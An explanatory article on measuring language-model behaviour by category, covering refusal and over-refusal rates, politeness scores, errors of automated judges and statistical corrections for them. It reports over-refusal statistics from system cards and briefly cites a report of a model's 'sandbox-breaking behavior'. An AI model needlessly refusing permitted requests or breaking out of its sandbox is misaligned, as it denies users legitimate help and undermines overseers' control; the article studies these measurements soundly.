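# Measuring Model Behaviour by Category: Refusal Rates, Politeness, and When Labels Are Enough

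## What is measured when a model's answers are sorted into categories?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Much of what people want to know about a model concerns its behaviour more than its ability, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime, is rude to a customer, or leaks private data. To find out, researchers usually give the model a list of prompts, sort each answer into one of a few categories, and count the answers in each. The share of answers in a category is the category rate. The best known is the refusal rate, the share of answers in which the model declines to do what the user asked.

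Sorting a model's answers into categories discards the differences between answers in the same category. A curt refusal and a long, kind one each add one to the count of refusals. Whether this loss matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

### From prompts to a rate

For *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent gpt-4o-mini 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of requests that a model should generally refuse. One prompt asks for instructions for hacking into a server that the user does not own. Newer models have long overtaken gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the numbers are useful here only as an illustration. A judge, which can be a rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, then labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided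 by the number of answers. Judges make mistakes that shift this rate, but we can assume for now that every label is right.

With the randomness in its writing switched off, the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts. Longjohn and colleagues then switched the randomness on, as most products do, and collected 50 answers to each prompt. Their best estimate was that only 94 prompts had a more than 95% chance of being refused. At least one prompt was hardly ever refused. So the model would usually refuse some of the 98 prompts but occasionally fulfil them, which a single fixed answer per prompt could not reveal.

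The randomness arises because a model writes its answer by drawing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(s_v/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_u/T) over all tokens u, where s is the score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only possible opening words are "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" scores higher by 2. The probability of "Sorry" is then 88.1% at a temperature of 1 and 98.2% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. (Always taking the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding, which produced the earlier figure of 98.) After each draw, the program appends the token and computes the next scores from everything written so far, so one unlikely draw at the start can turn a refusal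 into a set of instructions.

The output distribution is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to one prompt under fixed sampling settings. Longjohn and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and sampled only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. A different cut-off would have given a different distribution from the same model, which is why the definition includes the settings. A different system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, would also have changed the distribution.

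Nobody can list every possible answer, but a label shrinks the problem to a single number per prompt. Write x for a prompt and k for a category. Then θₖ(x) is the probability that an answer sampled for x gets the label k. For a list of M prompts the category rate is the average:

(θₖ(x₁) + θₖ(x₂) + … + θₖ(x_M)) / M

An evaluator has to estimate these probabilities from counts. If 47 of 50 answers to a prompt are refusals, the natural estimate of θ for that prompt is 0.94. An average refusal rate of 50% across prompts could come from a model that refuses every prompt half the time, or from one that always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the rest.

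Since the counts come from a sample, a second run would give a slightly different rate. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a proportion p estimated from n independent answers it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 100 prompts once each and refuses 90, the standard error of its refusal rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, from 84% to 96%. This formula assumes that the answers are independent. Fifty answers to one prompt generally provide less information about the whole list of prompts than single answers to fifty prompts.

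### An act and a matter of degree

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) first represents refusal as a function that equals 1 if an output is a refusal and 0 if it is not. However, its definition of refusal includes answers that decline only part of a request, and people disagree about how to label these. The paper therefore adds a second function, which counts an output as a refusal if the share of annotators who label it one reaches a preset threshold. If four annotators split two against two, the answer is a refusal when the threshold is one half but not when it is three quarters.

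Almost everyone would think of politeness, by contrast, as a matter of degree. An evaluator will therefore more likely ask the judge for a graded score, say from 1 (insulting) to 7 (very courteous). To report the share of polite answers, the evaluator must then choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as polite. Suppose ten answers score 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The share of polite answers is 30% if the threshold is 6, 60% if it is 5 and 90% if it is 4. Two companies could therefore publish rates of 60% and 90% for identical behaviour.

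Both examples use a cut-off, but the one for politeness applies to how polite an answer is, while the one von Recum and colleagues set applies to how much annotators agree. Annotators can disagree about an answer that isn't a partial refusal, perhaps because it is unclear. In practice, partial refusals and disagreement often occur together, because partial help is one of the things people disagree about.

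### Harmful prompts and safe prompts

A refusal rate of 95% would be a good result on harmful prompts but a terrible one on safe prompts. Longjohn and colleagues distinguish tests of whether a model rejects attempts to elicit harmful behaviour from tests of over-refusal, which means declining a request that is safe to answer. Researchers use JailbreakBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, for the first kind. XSTest, a collection for the second kind, contains clearly harmless requests and, for contrast, unsafe ones.

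Neither rate is very informative alone, because a program that refused everything would score perfectly on HarmBench, and one that obeyed every instruction would have an over-refusal rate of zero. Pooling the two kinds of prompt into one refusal rate would be even less informative, since the result would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluator included. Developers who want to show progress therefore try to show it on both rates. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones, which means a gain on at least one count with no loss on the other.

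Refusals also occur in tests that aren't designed to measure them. League tables of ability in the style of *The Batch* have to score these refusals, and how they score them can matter a great deal.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers the testing of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which hands some blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Because refusing these test questions counted as failing them in the second set, a low score there reflects the model's caution at least as much as its ignorance.

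### What developers reported in 2026

A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers tests on harmful and safe prompts, with both sets spanning 16 policy areas and seven languages. For harmful prompts, it reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the requested harm. This is broader than a refusal rate because it also counts answers that steer the user towards something safe. For safe prompts, it reports the over-refusal rate. The card gives both rates for the model reached directly through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and for the model on the consumer site claude.ai with one.

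| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |

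The top row shows how much a model's behaviour depends on where it is deployed. Fable 5.1's share of harmful answers on claude.ai is about an eleventh of its share on the API, though on claude.ai it also refuses a few safe requests. The API figure also depends on how strictly the judge grades. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from prompts about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many answers of this sort, including ones that discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge would have counted fewer of the same answers as harmful.

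The ± figures are harder to interpret. In its account of these single-turn tests, Anthropic doesn't state the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt, or whether ± means one standard error or a 95% interval. For the method, it refers to the card for Claude Opus 5, which refers to the card for Claude Sonnet 5. If ± is a 95% interval from the simple formula above, the API figure for Fable 5.1 would come from about 3,800 independent answers and the one for Opus 5 from about 55,000. If ± is one standard error, both numbers would be a quarter as large, but their ratio would be the same. Anthropic did pool Opus 5's API results over runs with and without extended reasoning, but that would explain a doubling, not a factor of fourteen. Either the sample sizes differed greatly or the intervals were calculated another way.

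The ± margin also doesn't cover everything that can change a rate. In the Opus 5 card of July, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a harmless response rate of 98.51% (± 0.14) on claude.ai. In September the figure for the same model was 99.54% (± 0.07). Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the evaluations. The shift of one percentage point is several times larger than either margin, and it moved Fable 5 from level with Opus 5 in July to a point ahead in September. A margin that reflects only one source of uncertainty will be too narrow. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, lists several sources, including the choice of prompts, errors by the judging model and varying responses to the same prompt.

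Anthropic states the size of some other tests. Its test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, and scores refusals and two other properties. A new test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, and Anthropic counts partial assistance there as harmful. Anthropic also runs an automated attack on each model's cybersecurity safeguards eight times to narrow the error bars. Margins of error tend to be much wider for long conversations than for single questions. In long conversations on suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% (± 9) and Mythos 5 in 54% (± 14).

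The 0% entry for over-refusal has no margin because the formula gives a standard error of zero whenever p is zero, however few answers there were. This is a weakness of the formula and doesn't prove that the model never refuses a safe request. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caution to it about its alignment tests, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

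OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no sample size or interval, but this matters little for the comparison. Even with only 50 independent requests per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, and the difference is 32.5. However, we can't conclude anything about the two companies by comparing 91.5% with Anthropic's 94.67%, because the prompts and categories differ.

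Google publishes less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card of September 2026 reports automated safety results as changes relative to Gemini 3.7 Flash. In summary, it reports that the two models perform similarly on safety and tone and that unjustified refusals are low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from February uses the same format. The tone score is the closest these documents come to measuring politeness. Developers can use these changes to check whether a new version has got worse, but customers can't use them to work out how often the model will refuse.

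The same difficulty affects a figure for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its products. A fall from 20 to 9 blocks per thousand requests would fit that figure, as would a fall from 200 to 90. In addition, the blocks come from separate classifiers that screen for risky cybersecurity and biology requests, whereas the rates in the table describe the model without those safeguards.

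Fable 5.2 seems to have slipped somewhat on the tests of harmful and safe requests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed declines on some of the measures in the model's system card but was not very worried, partly because most of the rates were still very high and partly because of a suspicion that the model was right and the grading rubric wrong in many of the cases marked as failures.

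## How are answers labelled, and what do labelling errors do to the rate?

So far we have assumed that every label is right. But every kind of judge makes mistakes, and these often push the rate in one direction instead of cancelling out.

### Phrase lists, classifiers, language models and people

The simplest way to label answers is with a list of phrases. A program labels an answer as a refusal if it begins with, for example, "I refuse to fulfill this request", so it misses refusals worded in ways that the list's author didn't think of. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, tested such a list on answers from Alibaba's model Qwen. The list labelled 24.5% of the answers as refusals, while a trained classifier labelled 29.5% of them as refusals. Human annotators then read 100 answers that only the classifier had counted, and found that 98 were refusals.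 If the rest of the answers that only the classifier counted are similar, the list caught at most about 83% of the refusals.

Keyword lists also count things they shouldn't. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a mistake into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue, to see whether it would ignore the mistake, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Their first judge was a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of a correction, but some of the inserted mistakes contained those words. The rule also missed cases where the model calculated the right answer without comment. When they replaced it with a language model, the share of mistakes labelled as ignored rose from 41% to 94.5% on a set of school maths problems.

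A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise refusals in wordings that nobody listed, but it tends to fail on answers unlike those examples. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier only on answers from Qwen, then used it on three other Chinese models. They warn that it may be less sensitive to the way those models phrase refusals. They checked 100 answers, all from Qwen and all labelled as refusals by the classifier, so the check doesn't show how well the classifier works on the other models or how many refusals it missed.

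The most flexible automatic judge is a language model that reads each answer alongside a rubric defining each category. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, combined this kind of judge with a phrase list. The phrase list labelled about 72% of the answers, and the language model sorted the rest into refusal, partial refusal and compliance. When checked against two graduate students' labels for 500 answers, the combined method had an average F1 score of about 92.5%. F1 falls when a judge puts answers in the wrong category and when it misses answers that belong in a category. However, each tested model labelled its own answers when the phrase list could not, so the error rates may have differed between models.

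A language model used as a judge can also label the same answer differently on different occasions. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful prompts to small open models several times and used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to judge the answers. With randomness switched off, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts. For 9 of those prompts (5.8%), the judge gave the identical answers mixed labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with 1 prompt in 643. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably caused some of the inconsistency.

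The wording of the rubric can greatly change the measured rate. Jia and Mu had a language model relabel 15,336 continuations using four versions of the judge's prompt. The share labelled as ignoring the mistake was 4.0% when the prompt was strict about what counts as ignoring, and 89.2% when it was strict about what counts as correcting. Two people also labelled 500 continuations. The prompt that was strict about correcting matched their consensus 84% of the time, compared with 63% for Jia and Mu's original prompt.

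The share of continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer was the same under all four prompts, but only because Jia and Mu left those continuations out of the relabelling. The human labels are better evidence that this category can be reliably separated from the others, since the two annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases. The distinction depends largely on whether the final answer is right, which is easy to check. Telling "ignored" from "corrected" requires deciding how much acknowledgement is enough. Telling refusal from partial compliance requires a similar decision, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the judge's exact prompt.

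People usually provide the standard against which researchers measure the other judges, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree too. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is

(Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected if both judges handed out their labels at random in the same proportions. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Khorramrouz and Levy's two annotators reached 0.84. Von Recum and colleagues set four annotators a harder task, choosing among 16 kinds of refusal, and each annotator's kappa with the majority was only between 0.50 and 0.61. All four settled on the same single category in 27.5% of cases. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual refusals, so people would probably agree more on ordinary ones.

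Machines did worse at identifying the reason behind a refusal, which is much harder than identifying the refusal itself. The best of nine language models, Mistral Large, matched the human majority 52.1% of the time, and a small trained classifier matched it 37.0% of the time. Guessing would have matched it 6% to 8% of the time.

### What counts as a refusal

The simplest scheme has two categories, refusal and compliance, so an answer that helps with half of a request has to be counted as one or the other. Many researchers therefore add a middle category, but they don't agree on what belongs in it. Larsen defines a partial answer as one that gives limited information with caveats or warnings. Khorramrouz and Levy define a partial refusal as one that carries out the instruction but adds a disclaimer, ethical remarks or some element of refusal. One of their examples is an essay on why Canadians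 shouldn't hold significant roles in tech firms, with a disclaimer about stereotypes at the top. The user got everything they asked for, so counting such answers as refusals would make the model look safer than it is.

Another scheme separates direct refusals, in which the model states that it won't or can't do the task, from indirect ones, in which it avoids the task without saying so. Von Recum and colleagues trained their classifiers partly on generated indirect refusals, which they call "soft refusals". These gently decline without an overt "no" and offer an alternative. Larsen's rubric counts a safety-focused redirection as a refusal, while Khorramrouz and Levy's counts only explicit refusals. If a developer trained a model to redirect users instead of saying "I can't help with that", its refusal rate would stay the same under Larsen's rubric and could fall under Khorramrouz and Levy's,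 although users would get no more help than before.

Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals by reason into 16 categories, which fall into two groups. In the first, the model should not comply, for example because the request is illegal, invades someone's privacy or conflicts with the developer's system prompt. In the second, it cannot comply, for example because it can't produce images, the question makes no sense, or the user asked it to fix a program without supplying the code. A plain refusal rate counts both groups together, so it includes refusals that aren't overcautious, such as declining to fix missing code. A developer would respond to the two groups very differently.

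The categories overlap: a model might refuse to produce a gory picture both because it can't draw and because the picture is gory. In a set of 8,650 refusals, about 28% received more than one category, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%. GPT-4o suggested the labels and one of eight annotators checked each refusal, which may have made the labels look more consistent than unaided human judgement would be.

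Labelling schemes can also differ in the unit they count. Liu and colleagues asked every question three times and counted it as refused only if all three answers were refusals. Under this rule, a model with an independent 90% chance of refusing each time would have a refusal rate of 73%.

### Labelling politeness

Work on politeness began with graded scores. For the Stanford Politeness Corpus, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) collected about 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request on a slider from very impolite to very polite. The researchers converted the ratings to a common scale, averaged them for each request, and labelled the top quarter of requests polite and the bottom quarter impolite. They left out the middle half when they trained and tested their classifiers.

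This was a sensible way to find out which words make a request sound polite, but it can't show how common politeness is, because the method labels a quarter of the requests polite whatever they say. A classifier that does well on the two extremes may also do much worse on the ordinary requests in between.

More recent work labels the strategies that make an answer polite. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and three language models the same 208 scenarios. In each, someone asks for an opinion on a performance or a piece of work, and the speaker's true opinion is given as a rating from zero to three hearts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the strategies in the 1,248 replies. The main strategies were positive politeness, such as compliments and expressions of interest, and negative politeness, such as hedging and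 indirectness. The researchers then checked every label and corrected those they thought wrong, but kept the models' labels when it was doubtful whether a phrase marked politeness.

People hedged less when they had liked the performance, but the models kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins measured the overall difference in strategy use with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows the more they differ. The divergence was 0.023 between people and models, 0.026 between Claude's raw labels and the corrected ones, and 0.073 between GPT-4.1's raw labels and the corrected ones. The labelling errors were therefore at least as large as the difference between people and models. Some of the errors might have cancelled out in that comparison, but the researchers could only find out by correcting the labels.

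### Two judges and 35,005 answers

Larsen's study shows how much a refusal rate can depend on the judge. He sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 20 times per model, at various temperatures. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the answers using the same rubric. Larsen dropped 35 answers without a usable label, leaving 35,005.

| Haiku's label | Llama 70B: refusal | Llama 70B: partial | Llama 70B: compliance | All answers |
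|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 197 | 6 | 28,136 |
| Partial | 1,580 | 1,842 | 532 | 3,954 |
| Compliance | 940 | 558 | 1,417 | 2,915 |
| All answers | 30,453 | 2,597 | 1,955 | 35,005 |

The refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama 70B's labels and 80.4% with Haiku's. The simple formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 points for either rate, which is too small because many of the answers share a prompt. Even if all the answers to a prompt carried only as much information as one answer, the standard errors would be 1.1 points for Llama 70B's rate and 1.3 for Haiku's, well below the 6.6-point gap between the two rates.

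The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers. Because most answers were refusals, two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71%, so kappa is only 0.62. More importantly, the disagreements were mostly in one direction. Llama 70B labelled 2,520 answers as refusals that Haiku did not, while the reverse happened only 203 times. When disagreements are this lopsided, two judges can agree on most answers and still produce very different refusal rates.

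Part of the gap comes from partial answers. Counting them as refusals changes the two rates to 94.4% and 91.7% and shrinks the gap to 2.7 points. The 940 answers that one judge labelled as refusals and the other as full compliance are harder to explain.

Larsen had no human labels, so we don't know whether either judge is right. If Haiku's labels are correct, Llama 70B wrongly labelled 37% of the non-refusals as refusals. If Llama 70B's labels are correct, Haiku missed 8% of the refusals.

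### How errors shift the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors in a two-way scheme. Sensitivity (sens) is the share of true members of a category that the judge labels correctly, and specificity (spec) is the share of true non-members that it labels correctly. Let p be the true rate and q the observed rate. The judge catches a share sens of the true members, which contributes sens × p to the observed rate. It also wrongly adds a share 1 − spec of the non-members, which contributes (1 − spec) × (1 − p). Therefore

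q = sens × p + (1 − spec) × (1 − p)

Suppose a model refuses 2% of safe requests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The observed over-refusal rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.74%, more than twice the true rate, although the judge labels nearly 97% of the answers correctly. Only 1.8 points come from real refusals. The other 2.94 points come from compliant answers mislabelled as refusals, which outnumber the correctly labelled refusals because compliant answers are far more common.

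The same judge would understate a high rate. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, the observed rate is 88.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel at exactly one true rate, (1 − spec)/(2 − sens − spec), which is 23% here. The judge overstates true rates below that point and understates those above it.

An observed refusal rate also limits how many compliant answers a judge can have wrongly flagged as refusals. In September 2026, Anthropic published over-refusal rates for claude.ai of between 0.34% and 1.54%. A judge that wrongly flagged 3% of compliant answers would have produced higher rates. The published rates could still be too low, since a judge that misses half of the refusals would halve the rate.

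False alarms matter most when the event is rare, as *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, ICML 2026) illustrates. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, which can slightly alter a model's calculations. The paper compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Labels at first appeared to change in 0.51% of cases on safety prompts and 0.14% on ability tests. But a closer examination of 63 apparent changes found that the model had really behaved differently in only 17. This lowered the safety rate to 0.16%, close to the rate for ability tests. A further test on 15 models also found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often.

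### Why more answers don't help

Collecting more answers makes the observed rate look more certain but doesn't correct for labelling errors. In the over-refusal example, the 95% interval narrows from about 4.3% to 5.2% with 10,000 answers to 4.70% to 4.78% with a million, and neither interval contains the true rate of 2%.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 1,000 answers and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They tried 21 true rates and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. The intervals calculated from the judge's raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

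The choice of judge adds error that labelling more answers can't reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models label 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

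In Messing's data, the wording of the judge's prompt explained less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, although its effect varied between judges. Jia and Mu's results seem to conflict with this, probably because Messing allowed only rewordings that left the rubric unchanged, whereas Jia and Mu changed how strict it was. Averaging over judges can't remove a mistake that they all share.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

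If the judge's error rates are known, we can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q + spec − 1)/(sens + spec − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174/0.87 = 2%, which is the true rate. For three or more categories, the same idea works with a table of the probability of each label for each true category.

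To estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers have people label a subset of the answers and compare the judge's labels with theirs. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). The study used these figures to correct rates from a collection of 65,704 pairs. It recalculated the result 10,000 times to get an interval, redrawing both the papers and the judge's error rates each time. The method assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the collection.

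The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If people label m₁ true members and m₀ true non-members, and the judge labels n further answers, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The first term shrinks as the judge labels more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. The denominator magnifies all three terms, multiplying the variance by 1.3 when sens + spec − 1 is 0.87, by 4 when it is 0.5 and by 100 when it is 0.1.

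The correction therefore needs many labelled answers when the category is rare. If people label 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers in our example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.9 points, which is too large to tell 2% from 4%. Almost all of that error comes from uncertainty about specificity. With 2,000 compliant answers instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

One alternative is prediction-powered inference. It starts from the judge's rate on all the answers and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the human one on the labelled subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version does better still:

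p = (human rate on the subset) + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge's labels. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the human ones, and is about 0.37 in our example. The next table compares the methods for a true rate of 2%, with 10,000 answers labelled by the judge and a random 200 labelled by people. The standard errors come from the published formulas and are rough, since only about four of the 200 answers would be refusals.

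| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | 4.74% | 0.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2% | 1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2% | 1.3 |
| Human labels alone | 2% | 1.0 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2% | 0.8 |

Although the raw labels look the most precise, they are the furthest from the truth. Counting the refusals among the 200 human labels beats two of the three corrections. Lee and colleagues worked out when human labels alone do better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and that it can label unlimited answers. The correction then wins only if both exceed 85%, even at the most favourable true rate of 50%. At a true rate of 2%, by their formula, both must exceed about 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between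 pairs of answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

A clear advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works if the true rate differs between the human-labelled subset and the new answers. Suppose the subset comes from an older model that refused 20% of safe requests. The judge's errors nearly cancel at that rate, giving a measured rate of 20.4%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would subtract only 0.4 points from the new model's measured 4.74%, leaving 4.34%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

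### Comparing two models

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models refuses more might hope to ignore all this. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

q_A − q_B = (sens + spec − 1) × (p_A − p_B)

Subtracting one model's measured rate from another's cancels the false alarms that occur regardless of the model, and leaves the true difference multiplied by sens + spec − 1. With the judge from the example, true rates of 4% and 2% appear as 6.48% and 4.74%. The order is right, and the difference is 1.74 points instead of 2. The ratio is more distorted, since one model refuses twice as often as the other but appears to refuse only 1.4 times as often.

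If the judge's error rates differ between models, it can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose it catches 90% of refusals from both models but wrongly flags 1% of model A's compliant answers and 3% of model B's, perhaps because B often opens with an apology. A's true refusal rate of 4% then appears as 4.56%, and B's 2% as 4.74%. Such a difference is plausible, since Larsen's judge contradicted itself on 3.61% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.44% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The same problem could arise between versions of one model if the new version declines requests in a different style.

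*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with an answer key, so the true result was known. The labels were "correct" and "incorrect" instead of "refused" and "complied", but the arithmetic is the same. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single set of error rates for both models increased the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval far from zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a sens + spec − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

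Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which also used human labels for each model, got the direction right but overstated the gap, estimating it at 14.9 points.

Fiedler therefore recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model before using shared error rates, and publishing both. Shared rates can still mislead when the difference between the models is small. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, 0.3 points apart, and the interval for the difference in sens + spec − 1 included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0).

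## What information is lost when answers become categories?

Sorting answers into categories discards the differences between answers in the same category, even if every label is right. When we compare two models, how much this matters depends on how they differ, and we can calculate the loss exactly for several kinds of difference.

### Two examples with politeness

Suppose a judge scores politeness from 1 to 7, and an evaluator counts every answer that scores 4 or more as polite. Models A and B both score 5 on 80% of their answers, but on the other 20%, A scores 3 and B scores 1. Both have a politeness rate of 80%, although B's low-scoring answers are insulting and A's are only a little brusque. The mean scores differ, at 4.6 for A and 4.2 for B.

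The Wasserstein distance also reflects the difference. It is the smallest average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn A into B, we move 20% of the answers down by two points and leave the rest alone, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

The rate can also change a lot when the scores barely move. Suppose each score is an average of several ratings, so values such as 3.9 are possible. After an update, 60% of a model's answers move from 3.9 to 4.1, crossing the cutoff for "polite", and the rest stay where they were. The politeness rate jumps by 60 percentage points, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores is only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Someone who saw only the rates would think that the update changed a great deal and that A and B behave identically, although the distance between A and B is more than three times as large as the distance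 the update produced.

When scores are whole numbers from 1 to 7, the mean equals 1 plus the share of answers scoring at least 2, plus the share scoring at least 3, and so on up to 7. The difference between two means is therefore the sum of the differences in rate at every threshold. The rates for A and B differ by 20 percentage points at a threshold of 2 and by another 20 at 3, which adds up to the 0.4 difference in their means. The rates are equal at thresholds of 4 and above, and the evaluator happened to pick one of these, so the comparison showed no difference.

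In real data, the size of the gap usually depends on the threshold, but the gap doesn't disappear. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked AI users to rate how important accurate output is to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 170 people who answered for both work and private life, the share giving a 5 was 15 percentage points higher for work. The gap was 34 percentage points for ratings of 4 or higher, and 24 for ratings of 3 or higher. The mean rating was 3.86 for work and 3.08 for private life. Accuracy mattered more at work at all three thresholds, but the gap was more than twice as large for ratings of 4 or higher as for ratings of 5 alone.

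### What exactly the labels discard

To state the loss in general, we need a measure of how easily one could tell from the answers which of two models wrote them. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If model P gives the answer y with probability P(y), and model Q gives it with probability Q(y), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The logarithm is positive for answers that are more typical of P and negative for answers that are more typical of Q. The divergence is the average of this logarithm when P writes the answers. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

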